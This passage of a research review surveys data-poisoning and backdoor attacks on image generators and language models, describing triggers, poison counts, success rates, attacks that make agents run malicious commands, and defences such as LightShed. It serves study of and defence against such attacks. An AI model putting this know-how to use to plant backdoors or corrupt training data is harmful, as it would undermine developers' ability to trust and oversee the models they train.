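Shan and colleagues tested four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures, using a latent diffusion model with the same general design as Stable Diffusion. They took three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 new pictures. They attacked concepts including everyday objects and artistic styles.

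The experiments measured success with an existing image classifier, which identified whether the generated pictures showed the intended concept or the attacker's replacement, and with 185 people's ratings of how well pictures matched their prompts. The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 poisoned pictures and more than 84% of the time with 200. The simple attack with mismatched captions needed at least five times as many poisoned pictures for a comparable effect.

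Some pictures from a poisoned model showed the requested object but were badly malformed, such as a dog with six legs, so counting only wrong objects would miss some of the damage. Among pictures that showed the requested object, participants considered just 40% usable after 25 poisoned pictures and 20% after 50.

A word that appears in 0.04% of captions would occur about 40 times in an update of 100,000 pictures, so 50 poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean ones for that word. In the model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the same word would occur about 400 times, and 50 poisoned pictures would make up 11% of its examples. A success rate of 70% or more in that model suggests that the optimised poison had far more influence than its share of the data would predict.

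Shan and colleagues found that an attacker needs more poison when the training data contains more clean examples of the concept. The experiments do not show that 100 pictures could corrupt a concept in a model trained from scratch on 600 million. The same word would then have 240,000 clean examples, and the 100 poisoned ones would make up 0.04% of the examples for that word. The small poison counts are most relevant to a developer who updates an existing model with a modest amount of new data.

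The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the attacker prepared the poison with a different model from the victim's. This matters because an outsider may not know which model the victim is training.

### Spread to other prompts

The damage extended to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" also affected the images produced for prompts such as "puppy" and "wolf", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected images of dragons and images in the style of a well-known fantasy illustrator. Images for unrelated prompts changed much less. Shan and colleagues present this spread as an advantage, since a developer could not avoid the damage by rewording the prompt.

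*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes poisoning attacks that made harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", produce unsafe pictures. Unsafe content also appeared for prompts the attacker had not targeted, which made the attacks easier to discover. The study identifies similarity between concepts as an important cause of this spread. A text-to-image model therefore doesn't keep the examples for each word separate, contrary to the assumption in the simple calculation. Clean pictures of related concepts can protect a concept, and poison aimed at one concept can also harm similar ones.

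When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts at once, SDXL produced poor pictures even for prompts that nobody had targeted. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) proposes that each poisoned concept makes the model's links between words and parts of a picture harder to reconcile, until meaningful prompts lead to incoherent pictures. This kind of collapse requires a lot of poison in total. At 100 pictures per concept, 250 concepts take 25,000 poisoned pictures, a fifth of the combined data if the developer adds 100,000 clean ones.

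### How long the poison lasts

A developer could try to remove the effect by training on more clean data. In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell only slowly during this training.

Cleaning the pictures before training has been more effective. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) learns what Nightshade's changes look like from publicly available examples, then estimates the change in a new picture and subtracts it. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed recognised Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the poison. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of the changes, which are much less varied than the pictures they alter.

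A tool trained on known poison may fail on an unfamiliar kind. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that LightShed did not effectively clean pictures altered with Mist, another tool meant to disrupt image generators. It also found that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o can strip protective changes from pictures when asked to redraw them, and participants judged the results less noisy than LightShed's. Artists who use Nightshade to deter unauthorised training therefore cannot count on the poison surviving, although it still makes extra work for developers who have to clean their data.

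### Backdoors by an attacker who trains the model

Other researchers studied attackers who fine-tune a text-to-image model themselves and then release it with a backdoor whose trigger goes in the user's prompt.

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents three backdoor attacks, together called BadT2I. The first places a fixed patch in the corner of the picture, the second replaces one kind of object with another, and the third changes the style. The trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen but still reaches the model. Although the title refers to data poisoning, the attacker controls the training, because the victim either outsources it or downloads the finished model.

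The extra control mostly serves to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. During fine-tuning, Zhai and colleagues compared the model's predictions for normal prompts with those of a frozen, clean copy and penalised any difference. For the object and style attacks, the clean copy also provided the target behaviour. To turn dogs into cats, for example, they trained the model to respond to a triggered prompt about a dog as the clean copy would respond to the same prompt about a cat.

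They tested the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the attack success rate and FID, which was 12.97 for the clean model.

| Intended change | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch with a drawn face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch with the letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
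| Black-and-white photograph | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The patches were easier to plant than changes of meaning, taking 2,000 training steps instead of 8,000. The object attack used 500 captioned pictures, and the model generalised from them. After learning to replace dogs with cats, it generated a kitten in response to a triggered prompt about a puppy, though the word "puppy" had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

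A patch backdoor largely survived another 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, so a victim who adapts a downloaded model to their own pictures may keep the backdoor. Common words were less reliable triggers. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion", parts of the phrase sometimes activated the backdoor, so they had to add special training examples to prevent this.

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) also attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with triggers in the caption. As in BadT2I, the attacker trains the model and publishes it. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, trying to make the model return one fixed picture whenever the trigger appeared. They did not change the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers.

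The attack worked best when the trigger substantially changed the encoder's output. The invented word "mignneko" did so in both data sets and gave good results. The word "anonymous" worked on captions describing faces but poorly on short captions of Pokémon characters, where it barely changed the encoded caption, so the model could not separate triggered prompts from clean ones and tended to produce the target for both. This agrees with the theory of backdoors in classifiers, in which a trigger succeeds by moving inputs away from the clean data.

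Chou and colleagues wrote that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, because these learn a "score function" (the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable) and not the distribution itself. This is a fair description of the difficulty with triggers in the starting noise. But their own attack through captions does not need a special loss function. For a picture x with caption c, a target picture y and the same caption with the trigger c′, the loss is

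(ordinary loss on x with c) + (ordinary loss on y with c′).

Standard training on both captioned pictures would minimise the same quantity. An outsider could in principle have contributed the second picture and caption, although the equal weights correspond to a poison rate of 50%. The experiment therefore shows that a caption can link a trigger to a target without changes to the training program, but not how little poison would be enough.

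*Backdoor Sentinel* nonetheless describes both BadT2I and VillanDiffusion as data poisoning. Later backdoor research has moved further from the training data. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes EvilEdit, which changes a finished model's parameters directly, without data or training. The paper itself studies several attackers modifying the same model in turn, which can happen when people repeatedly download, alter and share it. The attackers' backdoors can interfere with one another, a problem that studies of a single attacker miss.

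### A copyrighted picture in pieces

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) again considers an attacker who controls only data. The attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants a model to reproduce it so that they can sue the developer. Putting the picture itself in the training data would be too obvious, so the attack, SilentBadDiffusion, distributes parts of it among many other pictures.

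Software first divides the copyrighted picture into elements, usually four or five, and describes each with a phrase. An image generator then creates new pictures around each element, with captions that contain its phrase. None of the new pictures closely resembles the original. After a model is trained on them, a prompt that combines all the phrases can lead it to put the elements back together.

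The victim fine-tunes an existing version of Stable Diffusion on the poisoned data as usual. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a copy-detection model gave the generated picture a similarity score above 0.5. They took this convenient threshold from earlier research, but a court would apply its own test. At a 10% poison rate, the average success rate was 33% for Pokémon pictures and 48% for pictures made with the generator Midjourney.

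Wang and colleagues emphasise in the paper's summary that the attack can work at a poison rate of 0.20%. At that rate, about one in 100 generated pictures passed the threshold. The table combines two experiments on Midjourney pictures. In one they added more clean data, and in the other they removed some of the poison.

| Clean pictures | Poisoned pictures (average) | Poison rate | Success rate |
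|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 118 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 118 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 30,000 | 118 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 36 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 60,000 | 118 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0% |

The success rate follows the overall poison rate closely. For example, 36 poisoned pictures among 10,000 did almost as well as 118 among 30,000. If only examples with the same caption mattered, adding unrelated clean pictures should have made little difference. One possible reason is that the phrases describe ordinary things and also occur in clean captions, so adding clean data adds examples that compete with the poisoned ones. Another is that the model has to learn several elements and combine them correctly, and a small loss in each makes the whole picture much less likely. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

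A success rate of 1% would be poor for a backdoor that has to work on demand, but it may be enough for an attacker who wants evidence for a lawsuit, because they can generate hundreds of pictures and keep the best match.

Wang and colleagues also compared five versions of Stable Diffusion at 10% poison. On Midjourney pictures, the attack's success rate rose from 18% with version 1.1 to 48% with version 1.4, then fell slightly to 45% with version 1.5. They conclude that stronger models are easier to attack because they are better at combining elements. The comparison gives some support for this, but all five models come from the same series, so it is weak evidence about later designs.

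### Logos without a trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a model put a brand's logo in pictures whose prompts never mention it. The attacker adds the logo to pictures in a data set, blending it into objects such as bags and shirts, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the result online. The victim downloads the data set and fine-tunes a model on it.

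The attack exploits the fact that when a detail recurs in training pictures but their captions leave it out, a model can learn it as a feature of pictures in general. In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in various places, with captions that did not mention the toy. The model then put the toy in every picture it generated, even when the prompt was about a campfire.

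A logo that appears for every prompt competes with the whole data set, as poison does in an unconditional generator. Jang and colleagues also tested versions in which the logo accompanied a particular phrase or object. The table shows how often the logo appeared in SDXL's output after fine-tuning on high-quality pictures from Midjourney.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Any prompt | "4K, high quality" in the prompt | "Backpack" in the prompt |
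|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

At a poison rate of 25%, the only rate tested both with and without a trigger, concentrating the logo on backpacks made it more than seven times as common in the relevant generated pictures. Without a trigger, the logo appeared less often in generated pictures than in the training data, even when every training picture contained it. The model may have failed to learn such a small detail consistently, or the detection software may have missed distorted copies.

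Few people who inspected the poisoned pictures noticed the manipulation. But each participant looked for problems in individual pictures, and the attack requires the same logo to appear in many pictures. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o spotted the repetition more easily when shown several pictures together.

The logo also passed from one model to another when Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures from a poisoned one. They repeated the main attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, a more capable model from 2024. When all the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 28% of Stable Diffusion's output and 24% of FLUX's, compared with 45% of SDXL's. The models have different designs and resolutions, so these numbers don't establish which is most vulnerable.

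### Captions, guide pictures and preferences

Developers now often caption their training data with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and writes text about it. An attacker who uploads a picture with a false caption gains nothing if the developer replaces the caption. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to exploit this step by making small changes to pictures that cause the captioning model to describe them wrongly. This evasion attack on the captioning model produces mislabelled training data for the image generator.

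The attack succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, although the researchers had no access to the models' internals. This is direct evidence that the attack works on systems in production, but it concerns only the captions, because the services did not train a generator on the pictures.

Attackers can exploit other inputs in similar ways. ControlNet, an addition to text-to-image models, lets users guide the composition with a picture, such as an outline or a person's pose. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned its training data with guide pictures that contained a subtle trigger, each paired with a pornographic or otherwise unsafe image. The trained model produced such content when the guide picture contained the trigger, whatever the prompt. Like the earlier attack on paired road pictures, this one changes only the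 training data.

Developers may also train a generator to produce pictures that people prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) presents an attack on the preference data used for this. It points out that most previous poisoning attacks on text-to-image models targeted fine-tuning on captioned pictures or earlier stages of training.

### From experiments to production models

The main attacks assume different kinds of access, and only Nightshade includes a generator trained from scratch.

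| Attack | What the attacker controls | Models tested | Training on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Data | Latent diffusion model | From scratch, one million pictures |
| Nightshade | Data | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, DeepFloyd | Update with 100,000 pictures |
| BadT2I | Data and fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fine-tuning by the attacker |
| VillanDiffusion | Data and fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Fine-tuning by the attacker |
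| SilentBadDiffusion | Data | Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 | Fine-tuning by the victim |
| Silent Branding | Data | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX | Fine-tuning by the victim |

The results for BadT2I, VillanDiffusion and SilentBadDiffusion come from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. Even FLUX, the newest generator in the table, is two years old. Captions concentrate poison in the same way whatever the version, but success rates may differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models may be better at learning rare details, but the developers of these models may also filter and recaption data more thoroughly.

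None of these experiments poisoned the initial training of a production-scale generator. The closest evidence on scale comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which reports an experiment on OpenCLIP, a related kind of model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify pictures by choosing the best description. The researchers searched a set of 400 million pictures for ones hosted on expired domains that were for sale, and chose domains that cost $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the data, left the captions unchanged, and trained the model from scratch.

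The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture 60% of the time by poisoning 0.00025% of the data. This shows that a tiny amount of concentrated poison can affect a model even when it trains on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. But the attacker only had to change the label the model gave to one picture, which is much easier than changing what a generator draws whenever someone asks for a dog.

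## Experiments on language models that write text

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an autoregressive language model by adding documents to its training data in which a trigger phrase comes just before the text the attacker wants the model to produce. Most early attacks on language models did not use this method because their targets did not generate text.

### Language models used as classifiers

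Before chatbots became common, developers typically took a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small labelled data set for one task, such as sorting film reviews. The finished model produced only labels, so an attacker who flipped labels in this data set was attacking a classifier. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) cites five attacks on classification, from 2019 to 2022, and only one on a model that writes answers.

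A model that writes text may still be performing classification. T5, which Google released in 2019, does every task by writing text, so it classifies a review by writing the word "positive" or "negative". Researchers can still score this answer as right or wrong, and an attacker can still create a poisoned training example by swapping one word for the other.

*Two-in-One* (2023) concerns models that summarise and translate text. Summaries and translations have no labels, but the paper still explains that an attacker can create poison by changing inputs' labels to incorrect ones.

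### Code completion and instruction tuning

An early exception was *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), which studied attacks on software that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers added a few specially written files to the training data of two such systems, one based on the language model GPT-2. The systems became more likely to suggest insecure code in situations the researchers had chosen, and they could limit the effect largely to files from one project or developer. They also tested model poisoning, by fine-tuning the systems directly on the files. The target in this kind of attack can be a short, known piece of code, so checking whether the attack worked is nearly as easy as checking whether a classifier gave the wrong label.

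Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, poisoned the example requests and answers used for instruction tuning with a trigger phrase such as "James Bond". As few as 100 poisoned examples made T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative, which is still an attack on classification. But the poison also caused errors on tasks not in the training data, such as writing a title for an article about a new James Bond film. Larger models seemed more susceptible.

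Later attacks used subtler poison. Fendley and colleagues describe one that rewrites the instructions, for example in a biblical style, but leaves the answers unchanged. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) moved further from classification by attacking models that answer open-ended questions, which have no correct labels.

### Measuring success on text

*Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (2023) calls the effects of poisoning on text generation "poorly understood" compared with its effects on classification. The researchers poisoned T5-small and GPT-2 during fine-tuning, on tasks that included summarising articles and completing text. They compared triggers of different lengths and positions, and their attacks succeeded with as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned.

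The usual measures for classifiers don't suit summaries, because a summary may contain only part of what the attacker wanted. The researchers therefore devised separate measures of the attack's success and stealth, including a finer-grained one called Target Match.

Suppose an attacker wants three particular phrases in every summary of a text containing a trigger, and the model includes two of them each time. The success rate is 0% if success requires all three phrases, but 67% if it is measured as the average share of phrases included. To judge stealth, one would also check that the phrases rarely appear without the trigger and that ordinary summaries are still good.

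Some attacks have no fixed phrases to look for. Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the instruction data for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, so that it would write negatively about Joe Biden. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* reports the attack's success rate and the quality of the model's answers, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The quality rating is necessary because a broken model might also produce unpleasant text.

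Researchers can also make the target gradually less specific. In the *PoisonForge* (2026) benchmark, the attacker tries to make the model use either one fixed word, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as countries in Central America. The word has to appear once or five times in an answer of 100, 500 or 1,000 words. A program can check whether each of these attacks succeeded, although the attacker no longer dictates the whole answer.

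### Poison in the pre-training data

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses text from the public web. Developers usually choose the data for later stages more carefully, so an outsider has a better chance of poisoning this first stage. But it is also the most expensive for researchers to repeat.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots, training them first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Their attacker knew nothing about these later stages. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the formats of several well-known chatbots, none of which matched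 the format used by the models under attack.

They planted four kinds of behaviour and needed a different measure for each.

| Intended behaviour | Measure of success | Result after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Longest sequence shared with the prompt, as a share of its length | Larger models leaked more than clean ones did under a handwritten attack |
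| Answer harmful requests | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent increase |
| Prefer one product or a false fact | Whether the preferred answer is more probable than the alternative | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to an average token. A value above 100 means that a separate, clean model gave the average token a probability below 1%.

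Unlike the first three attacks, the fourth used no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked the relevant question. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They wrote 50 versions of each question, used 40 to make poison and tested the model on the other 10. The bias extended to these new wordings.

The third attack's failure is hard to interpret because the trigger often made the models answer harmful requests with incoherent text, which the safety classifier would not count as a success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to answer such requests coherently. They contrast their result with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that later safety training did not remove them.

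Making models produce gibberish took much less poison. This attack persisted when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, but was not clearly effective at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation. NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers worked on the study, reports that this significantly increased the risk of medical harm. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the corrupted models still performed well on standard tests.

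The poison rate is the same as in the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues, but the two results are not directly comparable. A false medical claim needs no trigger, and its effect depends on how much accurate text the training data contains on the same subject. If that subject takes up 0.01% of the training data, misinformation equal to 0.001% of the data makes up about a tenth of the training text about it. A statistically significant increase in harm doesn't mean that most answers became harmful.

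### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage in the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that much data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

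The planted behaviour was again to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The table shows the small share of the data that the 250 documents made up. Its last column gives how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required the same percentage of the data as in the smallest model.

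| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Doubling the training data doubles the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs if the attack requires a fixed percentage of the data, but gives no protection if the attack requires a fixed number of documents. The extra data may even help the attacker, because the developer collects text from more places.

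The mixture argument makes this result less surprising, since clean documents almost never contain the trigger, however many there are. The argument leaves open how many examples a real model needs to learn the link. Souly and colleagues add that larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

The experiment also provides evidence about a case that the theory of Wang and colleagues left open, in which the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the data set grows. The backdoor worked across a more than twentyfold range of data set sizes, but results over a finite range do not prove that 250 documents would be enough for any model.

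### Other behaviours and stages of training

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

In one fine-tuning experiment, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, learned to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. In another, GPT-3.5, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, learned to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

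The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. When they reduced it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The number is "near-constant" in the sense that it changes little as clean data is added, but 250 documents is not a universal threshold.

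They also fitted formulas to the results. For Llama, the success rate was approximately

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The exact form is uncertain, since other formulas could fit the same data, but the dependence on clean data is very weak.

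### Persistence and more complex behaviour

The 250-document result applies to models straight after pre-training. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish is an especially simple behavior because the model can do it regardless of what the prompt means.

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training would remove the German backdoor. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened it, and similar training brought its success rate in Pythia close to zero. The test favoured the developer, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know.

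Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined both the persistence and the complexity of planted behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning at most 0.1% of the tokens to make the models run a malicious command when a trigger appeared. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This training included example answers, preferences and practice on tasks that a program could check.

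The experiments used two kinds of trigger: a rare string of characters and an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The table gives success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, measured after all the training on clean data.

| Parameters | Ordinary-looking path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

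A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the rate would be about 27%. The measure is reasonable for an attacker with many opportunities, but the figures are not comparable with single-attempt rates.

The attack succeeded more often on larger models, although every model received the same amount of poison. The backdoor was weak immediately after pre-training and became visible only after the model learned the format of an agent's conversations, so a test of the pre-trained model could have missed it. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

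The form of the poison also affected the success rate. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.7% when the poisoned documents described the behaviour in ordinary prose, but 3.2% when they imitated an agent's conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can replace a learned pattern of response without correcting a false belief about what the agent should do.

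The attack was far less reliable at much lower poison rates. With 2,500 poisoned documents, about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with slightly less poisoned text, spread over 250 documents. This suggests that a harder behaviour needs more poison, but Hu and colleagues also gave their models much more clean training, and their low-rate result comes from a single run. The behaviour was still a fixed command, and they did not test commands that adapt to the user's system or subtle flaws tailored to each program an agent edits.

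### General damage depends on the percentage

The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough applies to backdoors. If an attacker wants to make the model worse in general, the poisoned examples have to compete with all the clean data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in language models that they trained with and without corrupted text. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text and found that the relative increase was approximately

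Δ = C · ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants for a given model and training time. If a were 1.5, reducing the poison rate to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a thirtieth. A fixed number of documents in an ever larger data set would therefore do less and less general damage.

The exponent a is unexpectedly not a whole number. In a smooth model, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The error is flat at its minimum, so this move should increase it in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires some departure from smoothness. They found such a departure in a simplified regression model, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and training limits their influence to an extent that depends on the poison rate. It is still a hypothesis that this also explains the behaviour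 of language models.

The two constants changed during training and with model size. In one comparison, both increased with size, so results from small models may not predict the damage to larger ones. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, and they warn that the formula may not hold for very small rates.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger.

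In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through such unrelated data. But a fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

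They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that Qwen3 had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on this mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so extra training time did not explain the difference.

Three other experiments produced the same pattern.

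| Experiment | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, learned from lists of numbers | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, learned from obsolete bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, learned from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as 7 by an image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, the training set always had 970 examples. Misaligned answers were more common when 20% of the examples were poisoned than when all of them were, so about 194 poisoned examples had a larger effect than 970. The last experiment shows that the effect also occurs in models that aren't generators.

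Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. When every training example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), the data cannot distinguish whether the trait (German) depends on the task or the trigger. Training tends to link the trait to the task because the task is the more prominent feature. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, which does not contain lists of numbers. Clean lists provide evidence that the task alone does not lead to German, so training links German to the name instead.

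In their model, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)).

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 63%, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76%. Adding completely unrelated data leaves L at 3%.

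The experiments agree fairly well. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German answers to zero, but similar data slightly increased misaligned answers in the third experiment.

The formula also suggests how this result could fit with the constant count. With a very large amount of matching clean data, the last term almost vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pre-training data contains an enormous amount of ordinary text without the trigger, so the models trained by Souly and colleagues may already have been close to this limit. Clarke and colleagues did not test pre-training, so this is only a possible explanation.

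Clean data can also weaken an attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can reduce the effect of another attack on fine-tuning, if the developer has enough trusted data. Clarke and colleagues also saw the effect they studied decline when poison became so rare that a typical batch, the examples used for one training step, contained none. A developer therefore cannot assume that dilution makes suspicious data safe. Training a model on the suspicious data alone and checking the result is not enough either, since the backdoor may appear only after the data is mixed with clean examples.

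### How far the gap has closed

The gap with research on classifiers has narrowed more for language models than for image generators. Researchers have poisoned language models from the start of pre-training, compared models of different sizes and followed the effects through later training. None of the text-to-image experiments are on this scale.

The kinds of behaviour studied show the remaining gap better than the number of papers does, because Fendley and colleagues did not count attacks on generation separately among the 65 papers they covered. The most precise results concern gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command, which a program can recognise. These are real attacks on generated text, but like classifier backdoors, they have one predetermined result. There is less evidence on biased advice, medical misinformation and insecure code that varies with the request, where an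 attacker might do more harm and the harm is harder to measure.

Experiments are also much smaller than commercial training runs. Souly and colleagues poisoned models with up to 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion and noted that the most advanced models are orders of magnitude larger. The results so far give little reason to expect that size alone will protect those models, but they do not establish how many documents are needed to plant a complex behaviour that survives a commercial developer's full training process.

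## Direct comparisons of classifiers and generators

Success rates from separate studies cannot show whether generators are harder to poison than classifiers, because the studies also differ in their data, models and attacks. In a few experiments, researchers gave both kinds of model the same or closely related poison.

### The same trigger in two text tasks

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, published the most direct numerical comparison. The table gives their attack success rates for a constant trigger.

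| Poison rate | Text generation | Text classification | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 68% | 18 |
| 3% | 58% | 89% | 31 |
| 4% | 61% | 90% | 29 |
| 5% | 63% | 94% | 31 |

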